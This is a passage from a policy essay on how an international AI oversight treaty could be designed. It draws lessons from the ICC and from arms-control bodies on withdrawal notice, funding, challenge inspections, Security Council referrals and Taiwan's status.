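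A treaty would need a separate provision for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but is not a UN member. China would object to Taiwan joining as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA, and they suggest copying that arrangement. A Security Council resolution would not solve the problem either, because it binds only UN members.

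Withdrawal terms are harder to set. The ICC requires a year's notice, which gave some governments time to change their minds. Finke recommends only four months for an AI agreement, because that is the fastest a frontier data centre has been built. With a longer period, members could remain bound while an outsider overtook them. Four months is short compared with other treaties, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements. Finke's argument is sound if the danger comes from outside the treaty, but weaker if it comes from the departing state, which could prepare in secret, give notice and begin training before the others had time to respond.

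The treaty could deal with this by combining a short notice period with duties that continue after it ends. Inspectors would finish any inquiry they had opened, and chips already under seal would stay sealed for a further fixed period. The departing state would also pay what it owed. The clause should state exactly when an inquiry counts as open, to avoid the dispute between Duterte's lawyers and the ICC over the words "already under consideration". The drafters could require a departing state to explain the extraordinary events that led it to leave, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does, but this would not prevent disputes. North Korea announced its withdrawal from that treaty in 2003, and the UN still does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate.

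Members should also agree on how the treaty's limits could lawfully end. Finke reviewed a range of arms and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. He suggests a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out when AI development could safely resume. Governments might be less tempted to withdraw if they knew the restrictions could end another way.

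Compulsory contributions have funded the ICC tolerably well, but an AI body should not depend on one or two contributors. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, only members of the Executive Council contribute, so at first either the United States or China could severely weaken the body by withholding its share. A fee on each monitored facility would spread the cost, and a reserve covering a year's work would give other members time to replace a missing contribution.

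The main text of an AI treaty should forbid every member to sanction the oversight body, its staff or its suppliers. The ICC's members put many of the court's privileges in a separate agreement, which dozens of them never joined. The ban should bind a member for several years after it withdraws, but it would not bind a state that had never joined the treaty. An AI inspectorate might depend on American chips and cloud services even more than the ICC depends on American software, so its founders should arrange alternatives even if the United States is a founding member.

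The treaty also needs a clause allowing referrals in both directions. The body should be able to report a serious breach to the Security Council, as the IAEA can. The Council should be able to ask the body to inspect a state outside the treaty, which would avoid creating a new inspectorate for such states. The Darfur and Libya referrals show that the clause should make these requests conditional on UN funding and a duty on all UN members to cooperate. The Council might refuse those terms, so the body should be free to decline a mandate it cannot afford.

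The rule for approving challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected sites at short notice, could matter as much as any of these. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires consensus in the Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each country use its own satellites and intelligence services, but these may not reveal what a computer is doing. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule: a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote to stop it. Singapore's proposal for the ICC also made action the default. The great powers may not accept such a rule for AI, and no state requested a challenge inspection in the chemical treaty's first 25 years, but a body that needs a suspected country's consent to inspect it can do little to check that country's compliance.

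### Where the comparison with courts fails

A criminal court deals with acts that individuals have already committed, whereas an AI oversight body would monitor companies and states continuously to prevent harm. Delay would therefore be far more damaging for the oversight body. Serbia arrested Ratko Mladić almost 16 years after the tribunal first charged him, and the tribunal could still try him. An inspector who reached a data centre even one year late might find that the developer had finished training the model and released copies that nobody could recall.

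Courts can also benefit from a change of government, as the ICTY did with Milošević and the ICC with Duterte. A body that must prevent harm cannot wait for such a change, because it needs cooperation from whoever is in power for as long as the AI systems are running. For the same reason, the absence of a few powerful states from a treaty is a bigger problem for AI oversight than for the ICC, which can still do useful work in the countries that cooperate.

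An AI treaty's rules would have to change much more often than the ICC's. Criminal law should stay stable so that people know in advance what is forbidden, and the ICC's members made its jurisdiction very hard to amend. A limit on computing power can become useless as researchers learn to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues would let the head of the technical body change some limits immediately for up to 30 days, after which the changes would need the Executive Council's approval. An AI treaty needs a procedure like this, but each state that ratifies it would be accepting future rules it has not seen. In that respect, the treaty would resemble the UN Charter more than the Rome Statute.

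Independence also means something different for an AI oversight body than for a court. Judges should not take instructions from governments about whom to convict. But decisions about AI limits involve judgements about risk, economic benefit and military balance, and governments will want to make many of them themselves. A political council could reasonably set the limits, with inspectors protected from interference when they report who has broken them.

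An AI body has one advantage over the courts, which offered most governments little in return for surrendering a suspect. Serbia and Croatia cooperated only after the EU offered them the prospect of membership. An AI treaty could itself offer an incentive, since its members would control most of the world's advanced chips and could share them, or the services that run on them, with states that accept inspection. The IAEA has long offered help with civilian nuclear technology alongside its inspections. Access to chips or services might persuade governments to join even if they care little about the risks of AI.
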